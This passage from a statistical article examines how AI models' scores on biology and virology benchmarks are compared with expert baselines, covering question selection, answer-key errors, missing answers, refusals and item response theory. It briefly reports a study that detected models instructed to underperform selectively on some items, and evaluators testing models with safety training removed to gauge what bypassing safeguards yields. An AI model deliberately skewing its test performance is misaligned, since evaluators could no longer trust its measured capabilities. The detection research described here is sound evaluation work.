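A different problem arises when a test's makers use experts' answers to choose the questions and then treat the same answers as the human score. An older example is GPQA Diamond, a subset of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA, which dates from 2023. The subset consists broadly of questions that the experts checking them got right and most non-experts got wrong. This is a sensible way to find sound, difficult questions, but the checkers' accuracy on them is bound to be high because the questions they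 got wrong were mostly left out.

Some of the original checkers' right answers on the GPQA Diamond questions involved luck, which other experts won't necessarily share. In 2024 OpenAI gave these questions to newly recruited experts with doctorates, who got about 70% right. Selecting questions by expert success thus raises the apparent baseline, and a model that scores below the original checkers may still match a new group of equally good experts. This difference no longer affects whether current models match experts. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, found that several models released by April 2025 had already reached or passed expert level on GPQA's biology questions.

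BioMysteryBench, a newer test from Anthropic, groups its tasks by whether any expert solved them. Each of its 99 tasks provides real biological data and asks for a fact about its origin, such as which organ a sample came from. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics* explains that up to five experts tried each task. Anthropic calls a task human-solvable if at least one expert solved it, and 76 tasks met that standard. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, scored 82.6% on those 76 tasks and 29.6% on the 23 that no expert solved.

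It is tempting to conclude that the model can do nearly a third of what human experts cannot do at all. But five failures don't show that a task is beyond experts. Suppose that all 99 tasks were equally hard, and that any expert had a 25% chance of solving any of them, independently of the others. The chance that five experts all fail is then

0.75⁵ ≈ 0.24

and about 23 of the 99 tasks would go unsolved by chance, which is the number Anthropic found. The experts' own scores on the two groups would look very different, although the tasks would not differ at all:

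| | About 76 tasks solved by someone | About 23 tasks solved by no one | All 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five experts whose answers sorted the tasks | 33% | 0% | 25% |
| A new expert of the same ability | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| A model of the same ability | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The 33% is the 25% chance divided by 0.76, the share of tasks that at least one expert solved. In this imaginary case, a model exactly as good as the experts would lose to them on the solvable tasks and beat them on the others, just because of the sorting. Only the last column is a fair comparison, since it uses every task. Asking new experts to attempt the sorted tasks would also be fair.

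The real tasks varied in difficulty. Otherwise, Claude Mythos Preview would have scored about the same on both groups, and so would Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model that scored 36.8% on the easier group and 5.2% on the harder one. So the labels do reflect difficulty, but they don't establish that other experts would also score zero on the harder group. According to The Decoder, Anthropic leaves open whether those 23 tasks are impossible or only very hard. It is also unclear whether a larger or different panel would have solved some of them. Mythos Preview typically solved the harder tasks it got right in only one or two of five attempts, so a sixth or seventh expert might have done about as well.

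Sorting also complicates comparisons with newer models. If a task counts as solved when any expert solved it, the panel's pooled score is 76 out of 99, or 77%. Vals AI's *BioMysteryBench* (2026) reports a score of 81.1% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 in November 2026, averaged over three runs and with refusals counted as failures. The two scores seem to cover different sets of tasks, since Vals AI's published error counts imply that it ran 90. If those 90 come from the original 99, the pool's score on them could be anywhere from 74% to 84%, depending on which nine are missing, so the model may have scored higher or lower than the pool.

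### When the answer key is wrong

All these scores depend on the answer key being right. The keys of the virology test record the consensus of a few virologists, who could all be wrong. SecureBio mentions a few cases in which models consistently disagreed with the key, and says these led it to think about how to measure progress where experts' knowledge is no longer a reliable standard.

Scores that stop rising can be another sign of errors in the answer key. Justen tested 27 models and found that scores on several older sets of biology questions levelled off well below 100%, which suggests errors in the questions or answers. If scores stay the same as models get stronger, some of the remaining questions may have no right answer that a careful test taker could find.

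The effect on a comparison depends on who tends to repeat the key's mistakes. Let *e* be the share of items with a wrong key, *a* a test taker's accuracy on the other items, and *m* the chance of giving the same wrong answer as a faulty key. The test taker's score is then

score = (1 − *e*) *a* + *e* *m*

If *m* is the same for the model and the experts, the last term cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The measured gap is then the true gap multiplied by 1 − *e*, whichever side is ahead. With 10% of keys wrong, a true lead of 33 points would appear as about 30.

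But *m* may well differ. SecureBio attributes the models' success to training on text in which expert consensus is well represented. A model that has learned the consensus would tend to repeat its mistakes and get credit for them, while a specialist who knows from experience that the usual advice is wrong would lose the mark. A consensus key can therefore penalise experts who are ahead of their field, who matter most to a claim about every expert.

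Correcting a share *e* of the answer keys can change any one score by at most *e*, and so the gap between two scores by at most 2*e*. GPT-5.5 led the virologists' average by about 30 points. To erase that lead, roughly 15% of the keys, or 48 of the 322, would have to be wrong, and every error would have to favour the model. SecureBio has reported nothing close to that. For a single expert who answered 20 items, however, each corrected key can change the score by 5 points. If the correction also takes a mark away from the model, the gap on those 20 items moves by 10 points, which could be enough to put the expert ahead.

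BioMysteryBench bases its answers on checkable properties of the data, such as which gene the researchers had switched off, rather than on consensus. Every question writer had to submit an analysis proving that the data contain the signal. Anthropic still had to remove four tasks because their wording was flawed. Faulty questions collect among the ones people got wrong, because a broken question is hard to answer correctly. Had the four tasks stayed in, they would probably have ended up among those that no expert solved, making up 4 of 27 such tasks, or 15%, compared with 4% of the whole test.

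When answers are free-form, scores also depend on the grader's judgement. In the 2025 diagnosis study, Nori and colleagues used a language model to judge whether each diagnosis was close enough to the published one. Physicians on Microsoft's staff then graded 112 of the diagnoses, half from MAI-DxO and half from the human panel. They disagreed with the model on five, and in four of those they thought its grading was too strict. An error rate of about 4% is small compared with a 60-point lead. But on World Class Bio, where a grader also checks free-form answers against a list of criteria, one wrong decision could cause a 50-point change in the score of the expert who answered two questions.

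## Why averages over different questions mislead

Even with a flawless answer key, an expert's accuracy depends on which items they answered. Suppose a test has 10 hard items and 10 easy ones. Expert A answers only the hard items and gets 3 right, while expert B answers only the easy items and gets 6 right. A model takes the whole test many times and averages 35% on the hard items and 75% on the easy ones.

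| | Hard items | Easy items | Raw average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 30% | – | 30% |
| Expert B | – | 60% | 60% |
| Model | 35% | 75% | 55% |

By raw average, B beats the model by 5 points, and the model's panel percentile is 50%. On matched subsets the model beats A by 5 points and B by 15, and its percentile is 100%. In the notation used earlier, the raw gap is the sum of two parts:

M(T) − Eᵢ(Sᵢ) = [M(Sᵢ) − Eᵢ(Sᵢ)] + [M(T) − M(Sᵢ)]

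The first bracket is the matched gap. The second is the difference between the model's score on the whole test and its score on the expert's items, which does not depend on what the expert knows. For B the sum is 15 − 20 = −5, and for A it is 5 + 20 = 25.

The second part can cancel out across a panel. In the example, the raw gaps and the matched gaps both average 10 points, because A and B answered equal shares of the test and together covered all of it. If SecureBio's virologists had subsets of similar size that covered the 322 questions about evenly, uneven difficulty would hardly affect GPT-5.5's 30-point lead over their average. It could still change the percentile, which depends on each expert's result separately.

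### What matching leaves unsolved

Matching does not show whether A or B is the better biologist, because their ranking can depend on which model they are compared with. A scored 5 points below the first model and B scored 15 points below it, so A looks stronger. But a second model that got 45% of the hard items and 65% of the easy ones, also 55% overall, would beat A by 15 points and B by 5, which reverses the order. Comparing these gaps is a sound way to rank the experts only if the model's score drops as much from easy to hard items as the experts' scores would. We can't check that here, because neither expert answered both kinds.

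Each matched comparison also uses a different test, so one model can have a higher overall accuracy than another but a lower percentile. A third model that got 25% of the hard items and 95% of the easy ones would average 60%, more than the original model's 55%. But it would lose to A, so its percentile would be 50% instead of the original model's 100%.

A percentile also gives every expert the same weight, however few items they answered. Suppose a model averages 52% on any subset, a weaker expert would get 22% of all such items right, and a stronger expert would get 60%. If each answer is independent, the chances of a misleading result are as follows.

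| Items per expert | The weaker expert outscores the model | At least one of 30 weaker experts does | The stronger expert fails to outscore the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 77% | 64% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 4% | 24% |

If each expert answers only two questions, a panel of 30 experts who are clearly weaker than the model would probably include someone who appears to beat it, while an expert who is better than the model would appear to lose more often than not. Such small subsets can therefore make a true claim that the model beats every expert look false, or a false one look true.

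Pooled accuracy gives larger subsets more weight. In the first example, the experts got 9 of 20 right, and the model would average 11 on the same items. These totals compare the model with the experts as a group, not with each expert.

### Three kinds of missing data

The harm from missing answers depends on why they are missing. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when an analyst can ignore the process that caused the gaps. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* credits Rubin with the three categories of missing data that statisticians now use, and *A Two-Dimensional Multiple-Choice Model Accounting for Omissions* writes them out for a table of test answers. Let Y be the complete response matrix, including the answers nobody gave, and let M record which answers are missing. Y(obs) is the part of Y that the evaluator has, and Y(mis) is the rest.

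| Kind | Condition | Example in an expert baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random (MCAR) | P(M given Y) = P(M) | The evaluator draws each expert's items by lot |
| Missing at random (MAR) | P(M given Y) = P(M given Y(obs)) | The evaluator assigns items by a recorded specialty |
| Missing not at random (MNAR) | M depends on Y(mis) even given Y(obs) | Experts skip items they expect to get wrong |

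When questions are assigned at random, one expert may still get a harder set than another, so a comparison with an individual expert still needs to use only the questions that expert answered. But random assignment doesn't systematically favour anyone, and the differences in average difficulty shrink as the sets get larger. The international school test PISA similarly gives pupils different booklets, so each pupil sees only some of the questions, as Robitzsch (2021) explains in *On the Treatment of Missing Item Responses in Educational Large-Scale Assessment Data*.

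When evaluators assign questions by specialty, the missing answers are "missing at random" in Rubin's sense if the observed data include each expert's specialty. The term is confusing because the assignment is not random. It means that, among experts with the same recorded specialty, the pattern of gaps gives no further information about who would have been right. An analyst who makes comparisons within each specialty can then ignore the gaps. Without the record of specialties, the same answers may be missing not at random, because the gaps still depend on what each expert knows and the analyst can no longer adjust for it.

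If imaging specialists never answer questions on cell culture, even a perfect record cannot show how they would do on them. The virologists' average of 22.1% therefore describes their performance in their own sub-areas, and Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* presents it that way. SecureBio's subsets also may not fully meet the condition, because experts chose the areas in which they claimed expertise and may know more about their chances on particular questions than a list of areas shows.

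The worst case is when experts skip items, and scoring the model on only the items the expert answered does not fix it. Suppose an expert sees 20 items and would get 8 of them right, or 40%, but skips 6 of the 12 they would have got wrong. The expert's score is now 8 out of 14, or 57%. A model that scores 50% on both the full 20 items and those 14 loses the matched comparison, although it would have won by 10 points on all 20. The comparison is unfair because the items left in it depend on how likely the expert was to get them right.

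Counting the skipped items as wrong would give the correct 40%. But if the expert had run out of time with six typical items left, the same rule would give about 28%, which is too low. The response matrix shows the same six dashes in both cases.

Robitzsch simulated two situations with 1,500 test takers, 20 items and 10% of the answers missing. When only wrong answers were missing, leaving out the blanks raised the estimated average ability by 0.16 standard deviations. When the blanks did not depend on the answer itself, counting them as wrong lowered the average by 0.14 standard deviations. The errors are similar in size but opposite in direction, so an evaluator has to know why people left items blank to choose between the two rules.

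In PISA's 2018 mathematics results from 45 countries, Robitzsch found that counting skipped questions as wrong fitted the data better, in most countries, than a model in which skipping does not depend on what the missing answer would have been. Pupils skipped 12.3% of questions that required them to write their own answer and 2.3% of multiple-choice questions, and the link between skipping and not knowing was stronger for written answers. If experts behave similarly, skipping would be a bigger worry on World Class Bio, which has free-form answers, than on SecureBio's other three tests. The effect may be much larger or smaller for paid specialists than for pupils taking a test with no personal stakes.

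Until 2012, PISA's organisers counted every missing answer as wrong, according to *Exploring the Multiverse of Analytical Decisions in Scaling Educational Large-Scale Assessment Data*. Since 2015 they have treated items a pupil never reached as if the pupil had not received them, but they still count items the pupil reached but skipped as wrong. Robitzsch argues that penalising skipped items is fair because countries could otherwise raise their results by teaching pupils to leave hard items blank.

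### When models refuse to answer

Models leave questions unanswered too, mostly by refusing those they treat as dangerous. In *RefusalBench*, Brkic, Weidener and Jovanovic gave 19 models identical biology prompts in May 2026 and found refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. If an evaluator counts refusals as wrong, the score depends on both what a model knows and what it is willing to answer. SecureBio's refusal-corrected score instead measures accuracy only on the questions the model did not refuse.

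On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, this correction put GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4 above GPT-5.5's 64.7%. GPT-5.4 had refused 35% of the test, and Opus 4 had refused over 90%. On a 100-item test, that leaves Opus 4 with the equivalent of fewer than ten items. A score of about two-thirds on ten items has a standard error of 15 percentage points, so Opus 4's lead over GPT-5.5 could easily be luck. SecureBio warned readers by fading the data points of models that refused more than a quarter of a test and adding a warning sign for those that refused over 90%.

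Simple arithmetic shows how much a refusal-corrected score leaves open. If a model refuses a share *r* of the items and gets a proportion *c* of the others right, its accuracy on the whole test, had it answered everything, would lie between

(1 − *r*) *c* and (1 − *r*) *c* + *r*

The lower limit counts every refused item as wrong, and the upper limit counts them all as right. On World Class Bio, three older OpenAI models had higher corrected scores than GPT-5.5 but refused about 16% of the items. The table assumes that GPT-5.5's score also leaves out refusals.

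| Model | Refused | Accuracy on the rest | Possible accuracy on the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | about 16% | 63.2% | 53% to 69% |
| GPT-5.4 | about 16% | 57.2% | 48% to 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | about 16% | 56.2% | 47% to 63% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.9% | 53.2% | 51% to 55% |

All four ranges overlap, so these scores don't show which model knows most, though they are enough to compare the models with the average expert, who scored below 14%. For Opus 4 on the pathogen test, the scores don't even show how it compares with a typical expert. Its accuracy could be anywhere from below 10% to above 96%, and that range includes the expert reference of 31%, which SecureBio describes as above the median expert's score.

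Smaller refusal rates can also change a ranking. Reflection AI tested 13 open models on World Class Bio, where its own model, Beam, refused 4.9% of the time. Beam scored 37.9% and came eighth when refusals were counted as wrong, but scored 39.8% and came sixth when they were excluded. Reflection AI warns that these corrected scores may be based on different questions for different models. On the other three tests it counts refusals as wrong, so those scores are calculated differently from SecureBio's corrected ones.

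A matched comparison with an expert has to drop the items the model refused from both scores. If an expert answered 20 items and the model refused 35% of them, 13 remain. If it refused 90%, only two remain. The remaining items may also be unrepresentative. If refusals depended only on how hazardous a topic is, and the evaluator had rated every item for hazard, the refused answers could be missing at random. But if a developer has also kept hazardous material out of the training data, the model may refuse most often on the topics it knows least about. Its corrected score would then be too high, just as an expert's score is too high when they skip the questions they know least about.

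Refusals can also be hard to identify. GPT-5.5 partly or completely refused 23% of attempts at one of SecureBio's computer-based design tasks, but usually still submitted a partially correct answer. SecureBio reports results for these tasks both with refusals scored as zero and with them left out.

Neither rule is enough when refusals follow a pattern, as a study of bias in language models shows. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) gave three small models questions about American and North Korean people. Only one model refused. It refused questions about North Koreans 2.15 times as often as those about Americans on one set of questions, and 1.76 times as often on the other. Dropping the refusals hid this difference. Including them did not reveal it either, because most of the scoring tools that could tell biased answers from unbiased ones treated a polite refusal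 as unbiased, which made the model look fairer to North Koreans. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate beside the scores for the answers. If the filter used to count refusals had missed one style of apostrophe, the ratio of 1.76 would have been 1.15.

The best remedy is to get the missing answers. SecureBio asks developers for versions of their models without safety training, so that it can measure what a model can do if someone gets around its safeguards. It had such a version of GPT-5.6 Sol. The safeguarded model refused one agentic task, but SecureBio found that the unrestricted version set a new record on it. Scoring the refusal as a failure would have given the most capable model tested a zero.

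### How far averages can distort a ranking

People who compare models face the same problem when some models have not been tested on every task. Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation*, warn that the usual fixes, discarding data or ignoring some tasks, can bias the result. They propose ranking the models on each task, giving equal weight to every position that an untested model could hold, and then combining the rankings. If the hard and easy items in the opening example are treated as two tasks, this method puts the model first and leaves A and B tied, which is reasonable because nothing in the table separates them.

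Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, measured how much simple averages distort rankings, using artificial data for which the true ranking is known. Kang gave each simulated system an ability and each item a difficulty, then generated successes and failures for only some system-item pairs. Kang ranked the systems once by simple average and once with item response theory (IRT), which estimates ability and difficulty together and so adjusts for which systems faced harder items.

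Kang set up four such tables, with numbers chosen to resemble different fields. In the three incomplete tables, Kang included a mediocre system that faced only easier items and an excellent one that faced mainly harder items. The last two columns below show the rank correlation between each method's ordering and the true order, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

| Imitated field | Cells filled | Difficulty gap | Simple average | IRT |
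|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 100% | 1.61 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Drug trials | 65% | 2.50 | 0.922 | 0.996 |
| Self-driving cars | 60% | 2.50 | 0.916 | 1.000 |
| Security software | 67% | 3.50 | 0.809 | 1.000 |

The difficulty gap is the distance on the ability scale between the easiest and hardest items. In the security example, a product that stopped the hardest attack half the time would stop the easiest about 97% of the time. Even with a correlation of 0.809, the third-best of the eight products moved to first place and the second-best to fifth.

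Kang then varied the share of empty cells from 0 to 70% and the difficulty gap from 0.5 to 5, which gave 150 combinations. When the empty cells were related to difficulty, the correlation fell as low as 0.24 for simple averages but stayed at 0.993 or above for IRT. When the cells were empty at random, the correlation for simple averages never fell below 0.77, so most of the drop to 0.24 came from who faced which items.

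The result for simple averages follows from arithmetic and does not depend much on the details. In one of Kang's illustrations, a strong system tested on hard items and a weak one tested on easy items both succeed 73% of the time. The near-perfect result for IRT is weaker evidence, because Kang generated the data with the same kind of IRT model later fitted to them. Kang acknowledges that this favours IRT and that real data may break the model's assumptions. In the four examples, Kang also chose the empty cells before generating any results, so a result could not be missing because the system would have failed that item.

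The simulations also had far more data than any expert baseline. Each system attempted each of its items between 100 and 1,000 times, whereas an expert normally answers an item once. If the true success rate on an item is 50%, the standard error of the measured rate is about 2 percentage points with 500 attempts and 50 with one. Kang also ensured that every item in the four examples had results from at least three systems. In the example of A and B, each item has an answer from only one expert.

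## Item response theory: estimating ability and difficulty together

Item response theory (IRT), the method that recovered the true rankings in Kang's simulations, models individual answers instead of total scores. It uses a formula for the chance that a given test taker gets a given item right. An analyst then looks for the abilities and difficulties that make the observed answers most probable. An expert who got 3 of 10 hard items right can therefore rank above one who got 6 of 10 easy items right, if the analyst can tell from the data how much harder the first expert's items were.

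### The Rasch model

The simplest version is the Rasch model. It gives each test taker one number, the ability θ, and each item one number, the difficulty *b*. The chance of a right answer depends only on the difference between them:

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − θ))

In this model, an item's difficulty is the ability at which a test taker has a 50% chance of solving it (Pena, Costa and Oliveira, 2018, *A new item response theory model to adjust data allowing examinee choice*). Ability and difficulty are both in logits.

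| θ − *b* (logits) | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a right answer | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |

The same formula converts a percentage into the distance between ability and difficulty, θ − *b* = ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)). If all 322 virology items were equally hard, the experts' average of 22.1% would put a typical expert 1.26 logits below the items' difficulty. GPT-5.5, with 52.0%, would be 0.08 logits above that difficulty, or about 1.3 logits ahead of the expert. On an easier item that the expert had a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would have a chance of about 79%.

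### Discrimination and guessing

The Rasch model assumes that every item separates strong from weak test takers equally well. Real items differ, because a vaguely worded question may trip up good and bad virologists alike. The two-parameter model therefore adds a discrimination, *a*, for each item:

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

On an item with *a* = 2, a test taker one logit above the item's difficulty has an 88% chance of answering correctly, and one a logit below has a 12% chance. With *a* = 0.5, the chances are 62% and 38%, so a right answer is much weaker evidence of the test taker's ability.

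Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted this model to the answers of up to 192 language models on eight safety tests. Discrimination varied roughly tenfold within every test, and they rejected the Rasch model's assumption of equal discrimination on all eight. But Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, used data from 172 language models on 22 datasets and found that the discrimination parameter did not help to predict held-back answers. They suspect that they had too few test takers. Both findings can be right because items may differ in discrimination even when there is too little data to measure the differences well. Expert panels provide even less data, which favours using the Rasch model for them.

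A three-parameter model also gives each item a minimum chance of being answered correctly, to account for guessing. This matters for four-option multiple-choice questions, where a blind guess succeeds 25% of the time. On SecureBio's three multiple-response tests, a blind guess succeeds at most about 6% of the time, so leaving out this third parameter does little harm.

### Fitting an incomplete matrix

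To fit the Rasch model, an analyst looks for the values of θ and *b* that maximise the log-likelihood, a measure of how probable they make the answers:

ln *L* = Σ [ *y* ln *P* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *P*) ]

Here *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the sum includes only the cells of the response matrix that contain an answer. The sum leaves out items an expert never saw, so we don't have to guess how the expert would have answered them.

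Adding up the terms assumes "local independence", meaning that for someone of known ability, getting one item right doesn't change the chance of getting another right. Five questions about the same failed experiment could break this assumption, because an expert who misreads the experiment may miss all five. Sijtsma and Junker list local independence as a general assumption in their history of the field, along with the assumption that the chance of a right answer never falls as ability rises.

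The scale has no natural zero. Adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves every *P* unchanged, so the analyst has to choose a zero point, usually by setting the average ability to 0. In the two-parameter model, the analyst also has to choose a unit, because doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every discrimination leaves every *P* unchanged too.

Difficulty can be separated from ability because of a cancellation. Take everyone who answered two items and got exactly one right. Under the Rasch model, the odds that the right one was item 1 are

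*P*(only item 1 right) / *P*(only item 2 right) = e^(*b*₂ − *b*₁)

and θ has dropped out. If 30 people got only item 1 right and 10 got only item 2 right, item 2 is harder by about ln 3, or 1.1 logits. A panel of Nobel laureates and a panel of students should give about the same result, although the laureates would supply fewer useful pairs because they would more often get both items right.

This is how IRT can compare experts who answered different items. In the earlier example, expert A got 30% on hard items, expert B got 60% on easy ones, and a language model answered both sets. A second language model had the same overall average but found the two sets more alike. Converting the percentages to logits gives these results:

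| | Using the first language model | Using the second language model |
|---|---|---|
| Its accuracy on hard and easy items | 35% and 75% | 45% and 65% |
| Its lead over A | 0.23 | 0.65 |
| Its lead over B | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| A compared with B | 0.46 higher | 0.43 lower |

The Rasch model ranks A and B, but as with percentages, their order depends on which language model they are compared with.

### The standard error of an ability

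When the item difficulties are known, the standard error of an estimated ability is approximately

standard error = 1 / √( Σ *P*(1 − *P*) )

where the sum runs over the items the test taker answered. Each term is the item's information. It is largest, at 0.25, when the test taker has an even chance, because an answer that was almost certain beforehand teaches little. In the two-parameter model, each term is also multiplied by *a*².

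| Test taker | Items | Chance on each | Σ *P*(1 − *P*) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 10 | 22% | 1.72 | 0.76 logits |
| GPT-5.5 | 322 | 52% | 80.4 | 0.11 logits |

These are best cases. If the items vary in difficulty around the same average chance, the sum gets smaller and the standard error grows.

GPT-5.5's lead of about 1.3 logits over this expert has a standard error of √(0.76² + 0.11²), or 0.77, so a 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 2.9. Ten items are not quite enough to show that GPT-5.5 is better than one typical expert, even though it is more than twice as accurate. About 13 would be enough. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the expert's estimate, so running GPT-5.5 another hundred times would barely reduce it. The average of 30 such experts would have a standard error of only about 0.14 logits if their errors are independent.

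### An expert with two answers

SecureBio does not say how the expert who answered two World Class Bio questions did on them. Suppose for illustration that each answer was either right or wrong.

If an expert answered only two questions and got both right, the likelihood keeps rising as the expert's ability, θ, rises, because higher ability always makes two right answers more probable. The maximum-likelihood estimate of θ is therefore infinite, or minus infinity if both answers were wrong.

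Analysts avoid this by adding a prior, a distribution that describes which abilities are plausible before anyone sees the answers. A common choice is the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives the posterior, the distribution of plausible abilities after the answers. For two items of average difficulty (*b* = 0), the results are:

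| Answers | Maximum-likelihood ability | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | +∞ | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| One right | 0 | 0 | 0.84 |
| Both wrong | −∞ | −0.70 | 0.85 |

The two answers have reduced the uncertainty only from 1 to 0.85. The posterior for this expert still comes mostly from the prior, which has pulled an infinite estimate back to less than one standard deviation above average. Statisticians call this shrinkage, and it is stronger when someone has answered fewer items.

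World Class Bio is much harder than this. If its items have a difficulty of 2, an expert of average ability gets about 12% right, which roughly fits the experts' mean of below 14%. GPT-5.5's 53.2% then corresponds to an ability of about 2.1. Whether the expert ranks above GPT-5.5 depends on the prior. With the standard normal prior, two right answers give the expert an estimated ability of 1.3, below GPT-5.5, though there is about a one-in-six chance that the expert is better. With a prior whose standard deviation is 2 instead of 1, the same two answers give an estimate of 2.8, above GPT-5.5.

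An analyst could estimate the prior's width from the other panel members, which is reasonable if the expert resembles them. But if the expert is one of the few leading specialists, a prior centred on the panel's average will pull their estimated ability towards that of an ordinary expert unless there are many answers to outweigh it.

Priors have less influence when there is more data. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use a standard normal prior for the abilities of language models, and it hardly matters because each model answered hundreds of items. Their priors on the item parameters mattered more. They split the models into two halves, fitted each half separately and checked whether the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half still had high discrimination in the other. Without priors, those items kept only 28% of their discrimination on one safety test and 38% on another. With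 priors, they kept 68% and 76%.

### When estimates exist at all

Estimates can be infinite or undefined even when no one has a perfect score. Fischer (1981), in *On the Existence and Uniqueness of Maximum-Likelihood Estimates in the Rasch Model*, proved that with incomplete data, a unique solution exists only if a certain directed graph is completely connected, meaning that one can follow arrows from every test taker and item to every other. Each right answer is an arrow from the test taker to the item, and each wrong answer is an arrow from the item to the test taker.

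A panel divided strictly by specialty fails this condition. Suppose items 1 to 3 are about cell culture and items 4 to 6 are about imaging:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 1 | 1 | 0 | – | – | – |
| Expert B | 0 | 0 | 1 | – | – | – |
| Expert C | – | – | – | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Expert D | – | – | – | 0 | 1 | 0 |

No arrow connects the two halves, so the data can't show whether A and C, who both got two of three right, are equally able. If the imaging items were two logits harder and C and D's abilities were two logits higher, every probability in the table would stay the same. Software that uses a standard normal prior will still estimate everyone's ability, and it will rate A and C equally because the prior assumes that both groups of specialists are equally good on average.

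If A also tries item 4 and gets it wrong, an arrow runs from the imaging half to the cell-culture half, but none runs back, and the estimated gap between the halves becomes infinite. If A then gets item 5 right, the estimates exist. But the connection between the halves would depend on only those two answers, so the estimated gap would have a standard error of at least 1.4 logits. Examination boards avoid such weak connections by giving all groups a common set of items, called anchor items.

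A language model also connects the table if it takes all six items and gets some right and some wrong in each half. In a baseline where experts answer only items in their own specialty, the model under test might be the only connection between experts in different specialties.

Difficulty estimates can be infinite too. The 23 BioMysteryBench tasks that no expert solved have infinite estimated difficulty if only the panel's answers are used, which is one more reason not to read much into the experts' score of zero on them.

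### How AI evaluators use item response theory

Most applications compare language models with one another, using data in which nearly every model has answered every question. IRT is often used to shorten tests, for example through adaptive testing, where a computer picks each new item to be as informative as possible at the current estimate of ability. Truong and colleagues report that IRT roughly halved the number of questions they needed on average. They also trained one model to predict a question's difficulty from its content and a language model to write new questions of a chosen difficulty. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recovered the scores on several safety tests with only about ten adaptively chosen items, which cut the cost by 97% to 99%.

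The fitted chances can also reveal suspicious answer patterns, such as failing easy items while passing hard ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed language models to behave more cautiously on some items than others, and caught at least 80% of these cases while wrongly flagging 10% of ordinary ones. In human testing, the same statistics can indicate cheating, but ten answers from an expert provide little data for calculating them.

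Studies that put people and AI on one scale are rarer. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) traces them back to 2016, when Lalor and colleagues measured the difficulty of language tasks on people and then scored AI systems against the human population. In 2024, Gor and colleagues estimated several skills at once from the answers of 155 people and about 70 AI systems. A much smaller recent study compared four language models with three physicians on 50 clinical scenarios and counted repeated runs of each model as additional test takers. Twenty runs of one model share the same knowledge and blind spots, so they provide less information than twenty separate test takers would. The difficulty estimates in such a study mostly reflect which scenarios were hard for the four models.

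### One ability or several

Using a single θ for each test-taker means assuming that someone who is better at one kind of item is better at all of them. This assumption fails in the earlier eight-item example, where A knew everything about topic X and B knew everything about topic Y. Both got five right, and when everyone has answered every item, the Rasch model's estimates depend only on the totals. A and B therefore get the same ability estimate, which does not show that each beats the language model on one topic.

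The evidence is mixed on whether a single ability is enough to describe a language model. Truong and colleagues gave each model one ability across all 22 datasets and predicted held-back answers with an average AUC of 0.83. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. Using a separate ability for each dataset raised the AUC only to 0.87. They take this as a sign that one ability explains performance well, but they also found that much of the predictive power came from knowing which questions were hard, so the AUC is a weak test of whether one ability is enough.

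Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested the assumption more directly and found that it failed. A single factor fitted badly and explained only 47% of the variation in language models' abilities across eight safety tests. Three factors explained 77%. Language models that refused more harmful requests tended to do worse on a test of answering harmless ones. Safety tests may be an extreme case, because caution raises scores on some and lowers them on others, whereas knowing more about imaging doesn't make anyone worse at cell culture.

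Virologists probably vary more by specialty than language models do, because a virologist can spend a career on imaging without culturing a cell, while a language model is trained on text about both. Tailored subsets hide this variation when experts answer only items inside their specialty. Suppose every expert is one logit better inside their specialty than outside it. The Rasch model would still fit their answers well, and the items would look one logit easier than they would for experts in other specialties. A comparison with GPT-5.5 on those items would still be sound. But a typical expert who gets 22% inside their specialty would get about 9% outside it, and the data would not show this drop.

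The usual remedy is a multidimensional model, which gives each test taker a separate ability for each topic but needs more answers. If an expert has a 22% chance of answering each of 20 items correctly, the standard error is 0.54 logits for a single ability. Splitting the items evenly among four abilities raises it to 1.08 logits for each. If experts answered only items in their own specialty, their abilities in other topics could not be estimated.

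### Whether items are equally hard for people and language models

If 30 experts each answer 32 of the 322 virology items, each item gets about three human answers. At a success rate of 22%, the standard error of an item's difficulty is about 1.4 logits, which is larger than GPT-5.5's lead. An analyst could instead estimate the difficulties from language models, which can answer every item, but this works only if the same items are hard for models and experts.

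An item has differential item functioning (DIF) if two test takers of equal ability have different chances of answering it correctly because they belong to different groups. This happens when one group's advantage is larger on some items than on others. If every item were two logits easier for language models than for people, the Rasch model would estimate the language models' ability as two logits higher, and no item would show DIF.

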